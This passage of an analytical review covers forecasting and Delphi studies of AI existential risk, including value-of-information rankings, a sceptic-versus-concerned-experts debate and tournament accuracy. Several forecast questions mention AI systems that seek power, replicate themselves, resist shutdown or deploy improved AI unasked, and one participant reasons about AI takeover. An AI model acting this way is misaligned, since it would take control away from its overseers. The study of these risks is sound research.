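| AI buys goods and services autonomously | 7 | 0.02% | 1.0 | 2 | 0.98% | 1.6 |
| **By 2040 to 2070** | | | | | | |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 1 | 1.59% | 2.4 | 4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
| High AI investment, little progress on safety | 2 | 0.54% | 1.3 | 2 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI exists | 3 | 0.37% | 0.8 | 1 | 14.71% | 1.5 |
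| AI does top executives' jobs, or research productivity soars | 4 | 0.26% | 1.3 | 5 | 1.12% | 1.2 |
| Charity collapses, or corruption or autocracy surges | 5 | 0.26% | 1.0 | 6 | 0.25% | 0.9 |
| Machines match humans in a broad exam | 6 | 0.14% | 1.0 | 3 | 4.19% | 1.4 |

Both groups ranked administrative disempowerment first among the 2030 events. They disagreed most about AI that buys goods and services autonomously, which the experts ranked second and the superforecasters last. Spearman's rank correlation between the two groups, calculated from the study's published ranks, is about 0.21 for the 2030 events, about 0.31 for the later ones, and about 0.05 when all 13 are ranked together. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

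These correlations are weak and very imprecise. With only seven questions, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to differ significantly from zero, and dropping autonomous purchasing alone would raise the 2030 figure from 0.21 to 0.60. The correlations also depend on which scores are used. Some raters give high scores to everything, and no expert saw all the questions, so McCaslin and colleagues also published standardised scores that compare each answer with the same rater's other answers. Those scores give rank correlations of about −0.14 for 2030 and 0.20 for the later events.

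McCaslin and colleagues point out that three of the 13 questions were in the top half for both groups: administrative disempowerment, the power-seeking AI, and high investment with little progress on safety. But if each group had picked six of the 13 at random, they would have shared 2.8 on average.

VOI also hides disagreement about whether an event would raise or lower risk, because it measures how far an estimate moves but not in which direction. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 10% and give an event an even chance. One would raise the estimate to 15% if the event happened and lower it to 5% if it did not, and the other would do the opposite. The event's VOI would be about 4.5% for both.

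On average, three events would move the groups' risk estimates in opposite directions. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would multiply their estimate by 1.5, and the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. If experts in virology and synthetic biology judged extinction-level pathogens feasible, the superforecasters' estimates would rise and the concerned experts' would fall. The same would happen if an AI passed the Turing test in the bet, though the superforecasters' estimates would rise by only about a tenth.

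It was also unclear whether warning shots would raise or lower the risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study on an online forum, a reader asked why the experts thought a warning shot would raise the risk so much, since it might also push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. It added that worried participants in the debate project, many of them the same people, had expected warning shots with many deaths or great damage to lower the risk. Forecasters in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* disagreed on a similar point, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill 10% of the world's population.

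All the superforecasters were sceptical and all the experts were concerned, so the study cannot show whether the groups differed because of their starting estimates, their training or their forecasting skill. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests another reason: people build their forecasts from different basic concepts. One person may think in terms of "institutional competence" and find two questions about government redundant, while another treats each crisis separately and needs both. The essay recommends that people forecast on each other's questions. In the conditional trees study, nearly all the questions came from interviews with experts, most of them worried, which may have made it harder for the sceptics to find events that mattered to them.

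### Disagreement within each group

Members of the same group also disagreed. For every question, at least one person in each group said they would learn little or nothing from the answer. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two questions about the same period had significantly different mean scores. Even the experts' mean scores of 14.71% for the absence of aligned AGI and 0.25% for failing institutions did not differ significantly (p = 0.638).

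The superforecasters' mean multiplier of 13.4 for administrative disempowerment comes mostly from one of the eight forecasters, who would have multiplied the risk by 100. The other seven would have multiplied it by about 1 on average. Three of them would not have changed their estimate at all, and one would have lowered it. Without the outlier's score of 25%, the event's mean score would have been about 0.5%. It would then have come fourth among the 2030 events in the table if the other events' scores had stayed the same, so the groups' clearest agreement depends on a single superforecaster's answer. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable for choosing which questions to study further, but it makes the group ranks a poor guide to what most members thought.

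Other ways of summarising the same answers put different events first. The superforecasters agreed most that the question about pathogens was informative, although none of them gave it more than 5.2%. Among the later questions, one that only the superforecasters rated had the highest mean (6.34%), again because of one strong opinion. It asked about AI killing more than a million people and the world responding ineffectually. When the team resampled the answers to simulate other mixes of raters, the question about power-seeking AI led more reliably, ranking above the other later questions 87% of the time.

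Most of the answers described small changes. For interview questions about 2030, the middle half of the multipliers ranged from 1 to 1.5 among superforecasters and from 1 to 1.2 among experts, even though interviewees had proposed most of these events because they would be important. If the survey had asked only whether each event was significant or routine, and had counted a doubling of the risk as significant, most raters would probably have called most events routine. Percent agreement would have been high, but kappa could still have been close to zero because the few large changes were scattered across different people and events.

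The absence of an event can also change risk estimates. The experts gave a 54% chance that developers would have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050. If no such event had occurred by then, they would multiply their risk estimate by about 0.6, lowering their average from 17% to roughly 10%. A system that only sorts incoming news would miss such evidence.

### How stable one person's ratings were

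The snap ratings, which the superforecasters gave about two months before the main survey, are a rare chance to compare people's significance judgments with their own earlier ones. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two sets of VOI scores was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31. Two forecasters had individual correlations above 0.8, but five were near zero or slightly negative. (The team lacked the snap ratings of the eighth.)

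Some scores changed greatly between the snap round and the main survey. Every forecaster gave the question on deep learning revenue a score of zero in the snap round, but it came second in the main survey. The forecaster who was the outlier on administrative disempowerment had scored that question at only 1.8% in the snap round, and its wording had not changed. The same person's score for extinction-level pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%, possibly because the team had written only part of that question when it collected the snap ratings.

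The group's ranking was also unstable between rounds. Seven 2030 questions from the interviews have mean scores from both rounds, and the rank correlation between the rounds, calculated from the published table, is about 0.11. That is lower than the 0.21 between superforecasters and experts on a slightly different set of seven questions. If the same eight people can reorder a list this much, a low correlation between two groups is weak evidence that the groups hold different views. McCaslin and colleagues also say they cannot rule out noise as the explanation.

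For the questions about 2050 to 2070, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.99, which makes the ratings look more stable than they were. One forecaster gave a very high score in both rounds to the question about AI killing more than a million people, and a single extreme pair of scores can dominate a correlation. For example, if nine pairs of scores are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, adding a tenth pair that is 40 points above their average in both rounds raises the correlation from 0 to 0.99. For the four lowest-scoring later questions, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

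Still, some results were stable between rounds. Five of the eight forecasters had correlations of at least 0.9 on the later questions, although one had 0.33 and another −0.37. The rank correlation between the group's two orderings, again calculated from the published scores, is about 0.83. On the later questions, forecasts of the risk if an event happened, P(U|c), were also more stable than forecasts of whether it would happen, P(c), with correlations between rounds of 0.92 and 0.5. For the 2030 questions, the corresponding correlations were only 0.2 and 0.37.

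This change can't all be attributed to occasion noise. The forecasters spent about one minute on each question in the snap round and about 20 minutes in the main survey, so many of the second answers may have been better thought out. The forecasters may also have learned something in the two months between the rounds, and the wording of a few questions changed. However, many real judgments of significance are fast, and a reader who decides within a minute whether a new paper matters is closer to the snap round than to the survey. The institute did not give anyone the 20-minute survey twice, so its data cannot isolate occasion noise.

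Some of the forecasters' basic estimates of extinction risk also changed. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four high-scoring events. By then, one had moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed. The group's average was 0.94%. McCaslin and colleagues say the two changes might be due to events since July 2023 or to thinking through the scenarios. The second explanation is plausible. *The promise of conditional forecasting* gives the example of an expert who starts with an estimate of 10%, thinks through one related event, and finds that the answers imply 13%. If rating events changes the estimate on which the ratings depend, each survey may slightly alter the judgments it is meant to measure.

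The five stand-ins, who knew the experts well, could not reliably predict their ratings. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' rankings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' scores. Autonomous purchasing, which the team had picked at random from the lower half, received the experts' second-highest score. The stand-ins did moderately well on the later questions. Each question had four or five experts, so the mismatch may be due as much to noise in the experts' averages as to poor guesses by the stand-ins. The guesses also helped decide which of the 75 questions the experts saw, so the experts may never have rated some of the 2030 events that would have mattered most to them.

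### Later tests of the same idea

No group appears to have repeated the study with new panels of experts and superforecasters. The institute did publicly post its main question, four of the most informative indicator questions and four conditional pairs in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), but few people responded. At an early count, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 7.9%, compared with averages of 16% for the study's superforecasters and 37% for its experts. The main question, posted on the same site in lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), had a combined forecast of 2% from 76 people. A combined forecast can show how much an event would change the group's estimate, but not whether its members agree.

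Dai and colleagues, three of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, have since used VOI to test language models. They asked eight models to propose an indicator question for each of 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market. They compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after the answer to the indicator question became known. This method measures actual changes in a forecast, whereas the conditional trees study relied on what people said would change their forecasts. The best model's questions scored 0.016 bits on average, compared with 0.007 bits for randomly chosen moments. The largest movement in each period, which nobody could have identified in advance, averaged 0.129 bits. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, so the score of any single question is unreliable.

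Small differences in wording greatly affected the scores. After the Louvre jewel theft, one model generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved when police made two arrests, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when traders had already taken most of the news into account, so the second scored 0.002 bits. Two experts who name the "same" warning sign may likewise have in mind thresholds that would be crossed at different times, and a rating applies only to the written version.

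Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether a language model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They asked models to predict which factual points their forecasts of an event would disagree on, then had them forecast the event many times and recorded the actual points of disagreement. The predictions matched the actual points less often than a random reshuffling of the same points would have. Before one basketball game, for example, a model predicted that its forecasts would differ over free throws, but they differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. The model already had all the scouting reports behind those forecasts, so missing information does not explain the failure.

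People may be better than these models at predicting what would change their estimates, and a point on which forecasts disagree differs somewhat from an event that would change one person's estimate. But the conditional trees study depends on people being able to say in advance what would change their minds, and nobody has yet checked whether its raters could. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this once the 2030 questions have answers, by asking the same people for new estimates of extinction risk and comparing them with the estimates they said they would give.

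## Structured debates between experts and forecasters who disagree

The superforecasters who rated events for the conditional trees study had already spent April and May 2023 debating AI risk with worried experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran that debate to find out why the two sides disagreed so strongly, and asked them to search together for nearer-term events that would change their minds. Both sides learned each other's arguments well but hardly changed their views.

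### The 2022 tournament

The debate followed a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and offered incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The two groups differed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

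Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. They would find this puzzling if the forecasters had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that supports their existing views, and do so more freely when the outcome is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, since an unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far surpasses humans would make the same pattern of forecasts. It is harder to explain in this way why the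 strongest believers misjudged other people's views.

Some readers suspected a simpler explanation, that many superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk and that too few of the experts could make those arguments well. The institute designed the 2023 debate partly to test this.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the debate as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would move them. Scholars who had completed such projects told the survey behind *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) that the usual result was a deeper understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. (The survey left out anyone whose collaboration had collapsed.)

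The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the institute expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved them. The useful evidence is whether the gap between the groups changed during the study. Its initial size doesn't show how far experts in general disagree, because the institute chose people who disagreed.

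The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some worked longer without pay. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had assigned reading on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with outside specialists. Both sides argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for indicator questions together.

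The search produced about 250 ideas. Staff turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour. Participants gave the same kinds of probability as in the conditional trees study, but for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

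Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of that catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments were not the main reason. Three of the six cited that spring's policy responses to AI, which followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had come to think an AI takeover was more likely relative to a catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

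These changes are also a small test of whether people can say in advance what would change their minds. Concerned participants had often expected that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates. Yet one lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had shifted and a slowdown in AI research seemed more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues call such answers inconsistent, although a shift in public attitudes across several countries may reasonably count for more than any one law.

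More time to think could reverse a judgment. In the ten-minute version of one question, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. So concerned participants judged that deadly warning shots would lower the risk only in the longer version, and only some of them did.

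### Value of discrimination

Value of information concerns one person's estimate. To find out whether an answer would bring two people together, Rosenberg and colleagues use *value of discrimination*, or VOD, which is the expected fall in their disagreement once the question has an answer. They measure the disagreement between two probabilities, a and b, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence taken in both directions:

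D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

For an indicator event c, the value of discrimination is then:

VOD = D(now) − [P(c) · D(if c happens) + P(not c) · D(if c does not happen)]

Here D(now) measures how far apart the two people's current estimates of a catastrophe are, and the other two terms measure how far apart their estimates would be after learning the answer. They usually disagree about P(c) as well, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. If VOD is positive, they should expect the answer to bring their estimates closer together, and if it is negative, further apart. Dividing VOD by D(now) gives the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove.

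The question with the best record asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Pairing each of the 11 sceptics with each of the 11 concerned participants gives 121 pairs. The median pair on this question was a sceptic called Blake in the study and a concerned participant called Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR or a similar group would reach this conclusion, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance, which makes the compromise about 22%.

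If METR reported those abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30.3 percentage points. If it did not, Blake's would stay just below 0.20% and Yael's would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. The weighted average of the two gaps is about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the study's logarithmic scale, the expected reduction is 5.35%.

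So Blake and Yael would move closer to agreement only if METR found nothing, and only because Yael would then worry less.

A question can matter a great deal to both sides without, on average, narrowing the gap between them. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1%, a concerned expert puts it at 20%, and both give some event a 50% chance. If the event happens, their estimates rise to 1.5% and 30%. If it doesn't, they fall to 0.5% and 10%. The question would score about 2.4% of the maximum value of information for the sceptic and 6.5% for the expert, more than the median score of any 2030 question in either group. But the gap would be 28.5 percentage points if the event happened and 9.5 if it didn't, which averages to 19, the same as the current gap.

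Two people can expect learning whether an event happened to reduce their disagreement only if they currently disagree about how likely the event is. This is because each person's two conditional estimates, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, must average to their current estimate.

The table gives the median answers for some of the 2030 questions. Medians in the same row may come from different people.

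| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 5.35% narrower |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.11% narrower |
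| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software unasked | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% | 1.58% narrower |
| US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.03% wider |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 1.95% wider |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 10.33% wider |

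The question about alignment researchers was the most informative of the 2030 questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their estimates. One sceptic said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me." The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that each side treated a change of mind among its peers as a sign of strong new evidence. If so, each side trusted mainly its own kind of expert to recognise such evidence.

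Rosenberg and colleagues report that, apart from these questions about peers, the two groups' top questions did not overlap. That result depends on their ranking the questions by raw value of information. If the published scores are instead ranked as a share of each person's maximum, as in the conditional trees study, the detailed METR question comes second for the sceptics and fifth for the concerned group. The two sides therefore agreed somewhat more about which events matter than the report suggests.

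They also agreed that some events don't matter. The median person in each group would have learned nothing from the answers to six questions, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether AI alone would write published review articles and bestselling apps. But two of the six dealt with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being shut down. Both sides thought that idea important, so those two questions probably scored zero because of how they were worded.

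Even people on the same side could interpret the same event in opposite ways. Some concerned participants thought the METR finding would be bad news because dangerous abilities would have arrived early, and others good news because evaluators would have caught them in time. In response to a year of worldwide economic growth above 15% by 2070, ten of the 22 participants would have raised their estimate of the risk, eight would have lowered it and four would have left it unchanged. Some saw such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was coming.

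### Why the gap persisted

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the best three arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. For example, both groups wrote that sceptics think killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk rests on theory. This is decent evidence, but an accurate summary of an argument may not convey why its supporters find it convincing. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and the institute did not ask everyone directly whether they felt understood. Lack of engagement is even less likely to be the cause for the sceptics, who put in 80 hours, than for the concerned group.

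The two sides had different short-term expectations. In the ten-minute version of the METR question, the median concerned participant gave the finding a 40% chance and the median sceptic 1%. But learning the answer to any one near-term question would be expected to remove at most about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. Nobody forecast the combined effect of several surprising events, which could be larger.

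Small expected changes in a forecast are partly a result of a low starting estimate. A person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or higher, because a greater chance would imply a current estimate above 0.1%. Such a person may still be open to evidence. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold after the METR finding, but thought the finding very unlikely.

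Some of the participants' apparent disagreement about what an event would mean may also have arisen because they imagined different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person might picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that only technically meets the criteria.

Longer-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in putting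 AI to use.

The groups' answers were closer in a survey about a wider range of harms from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
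| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group gave these harms a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. (The medians for separate periods need not add up to these totals.) The longer horizon does not explain all of the convergence, because the survey also changed the outcome from existential catastrophe to a wider set of harms. For the period to 2100, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe and less than five times for the wider harms. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increased the gap from about 20 to 27, and only the longer horizon reduced it.

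Agreement about risk over the next thousand years also does little to settle which developments matter now. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 has less reason to treat a new AI result as urgent than someone who expects most of it before 2045.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader views of how the world works. The sceptics usually started from the observation that the world changes slowly, and thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, and thought humanity would survive only if many things went right. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics also wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated, while the concerned group gave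 more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

This explanation fits what the participants wrote and would account for their reluctance to follow the other side's experts, but it is the least tested. The institute drew it from the discussions and did not measure participants' general outlook separately, so the institute cannot show that differences in outlook caused the differences in estimates. Training, personality and social pressure could have shaped both.

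### Does accuracy on near events show whom to trust?

A track record might settle whose judgment is better if argument cannot. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that AI systems achieved.

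| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' expectations by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are probably little stronger as evidence than a single result, and favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. That is still a reason to give more weight to the experts' forecasts of AI capabilities.

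The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it by more. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. In these examples, experts expected faster change in their own fields than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

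Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a forecaster who expects more of the same can score about as well as one who recognises an important development.

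The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This counts against trusting the superforecasters' low estimates merely because they have good records on other questions, or the experts' high estimates because AI progress surprised them less.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress. But the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate already agreed that powerful AI was likely this century. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals and whether people would control them in time, and the 38 settled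 questions did not test those judgments.

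## Delphi and rating studies of AI risks and capabilities

A Delphi study lets experts influence one another only through anonymous ratings and written reasons, so it can include far more people than the 2023 debate, which brought sceptics and worried experts into direct contact for eight weeks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which had 272 experts, is the main Delphi study of AI risk. The experts agreed fairly well about who is most exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them, but much less about which risks are most worrying and how likely each is to cause a catastrophe.

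### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, the organisers write a questionnaire and recruit a panel of experts. In the first round, each expert answers alone and usually gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and reasons, and in the second round each expert may keep or change their earlier ratings. The rounds continue until the experts agree, their answers stop changing, or a preset number of rounds is complete. The organisers then combine the final ratings, usually giving each expert equal weight.

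Baret, Révai and colleagues reviewed such methods for the OECD. They explain that anonymity should reduce the pressure to conform and stop dominant people from imposing their opinions, while the feedback should let experts learn from one another. Other methods allow more contact, such as the IDEA protocol, in which experts meet to discuss their first estimates before making their final ones.

Ipsos, a research company that ran a Delphi study on AI and skills, says the method rests on the principle that experts can judge likely futures better together than any of them could alone. That supports using the group's combined answer, but it doesn't mean that the members will agree. Some organisers are more interested in the disagreements. For example, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a two-round version called a Policy Delphi to examine the main tensions that European policymakers, researchers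 and NGOs saw in AI governance.

### Where the 272 experts agreed

The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the group's ratings, one another's comments, and summaries written by a language model, and could revise their answers. The questions were the same in all three rounds, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three.

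Experts rated only the risks in which they said they had expertise, except in one question about their top concerns. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts rated seven kinds of actor, including AI developers, users and governments, on how vulnerable they were to the risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. They also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. All these ratings used a scale from 1 to 5. The paper's methods section defines consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it.

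By this measure, agreement was strongest about extreme cases. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of actor and risk with a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). They generally agreed that AI users and the public were highly vulnerable, and that companies providing computing power and data were not. They also mostly agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI had the greatest responsibility.

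Some of the contrast between 81% and 14% comes from how medians work. If the median is 5, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, so the panel is already close to having 60% on the median. A median of 3 doesn't require that many experts to choose 3. A panel that disagrees widely also tends to have a median near the middle. If half the experts choose 1 and half choose 5, the median is 3, although nobody thinks the actor is moderately vulnerable.

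It is also unclear which rule produced the percentages. In the supplement, the threshold is more than 50% of ratings on the median, not 60%, and the charts mark consensus wherever a pair passes the 90% test alone. If the team used only that test, the contrast is more impressive, because an extreme median of 5 has only two ratings within one point of it (4 and 5), while a median of 3 has three.

The experts agreed less when they had to choose between risks. All 272 saw the full list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, while 23.5% picked power centralisation and 22.1% picked disinformation and influence. If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have picked each one.

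Of the study's questions, this one comes closest to asking for a judgment of significance, because respondents had to decide what deserves attention. The answers still somewhat understate agreement because several of the risks overlap. Two experts with the same worry about AI-designed weapons could have chosen different risks, one "weapons and cyberattacks" and the other "dangerous capabilities".

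### Disagreement about catastrophe

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. The team adapted the scale from an existing framework for classifying AI harms. Experts rated each risk twice, once assuming organisations and governments added no new AI-specific protections, and once assuming they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

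The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody added new protections. The study gives a confidence interval for each average but not the spread of individual answers. The last column is a rough estimate of that spread, calculated from the interval and the number of experts.

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Estimated standard deviation between experts |
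|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 27 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 20 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 29 points |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 29 points |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 20 points |

The estimates in the last column assume that everyone who claimed expertise in a risk rated it. If a fifth did not, the standard deviations would be about a tenth smaller but still larger than the means. For weapons and cyberattacks, a mean of 21% with a spread that wide is possible only if at least one expert put the chance of catastrophe above 50%, and many others probably put it well below 21%.

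The team reports that most experts' overall severity scores clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but that the experts "diverge sharply" on how likely the worst outcomes are. They disagreed more about risks with no past cases to judge from, such as misalignment and power centralisation, than about risks such as cybercrime.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, reports the best-known result, that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Those figures are averages, which a few very high answers can lift above 10%, so they do not show that most experts put any particular risk above 10%. The ranking is also imprecise. The five most severe risks are within 0.05 of a point of one another, and different people rated each of them, so a risk could rank higher because its specialists are harsher raters.

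The experts' comments suggest that some of the spread came from different readings of the scale. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy, among other things. The first two are equally bad only if each death is valued at $100,000. One expert thought cyberattacks already did enough damage each year to count as more than catastrophic. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the losses would count as catastrophic even if AI benefited society overall. A third asked whether to rate all the harm involving AI, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it.

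Two experts who expect the same future could give very different ratings if they answered these questions differently. The scale also had a gap, since a $50 billion loss was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The team had raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion after a trial with six people, because some risks already cost more than that each year.

There is little to check these probabilities against. The team found its averages consistent with those on forecasting sites "within an order of magnitude", which allows for a tenfold difference. The team also notes that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they specialise in.

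The items were broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and a single person misusing an ordinary chatbot. An expert may consider this the gravest AI risk and still regard a particular AI cyberattack as routine. Agreement on the list of risks is therefore weak evidence that experts would agree on the next piece of news. A three-round study that takes three months would also be too slow for judging most news.

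### Disagreements about facts and values

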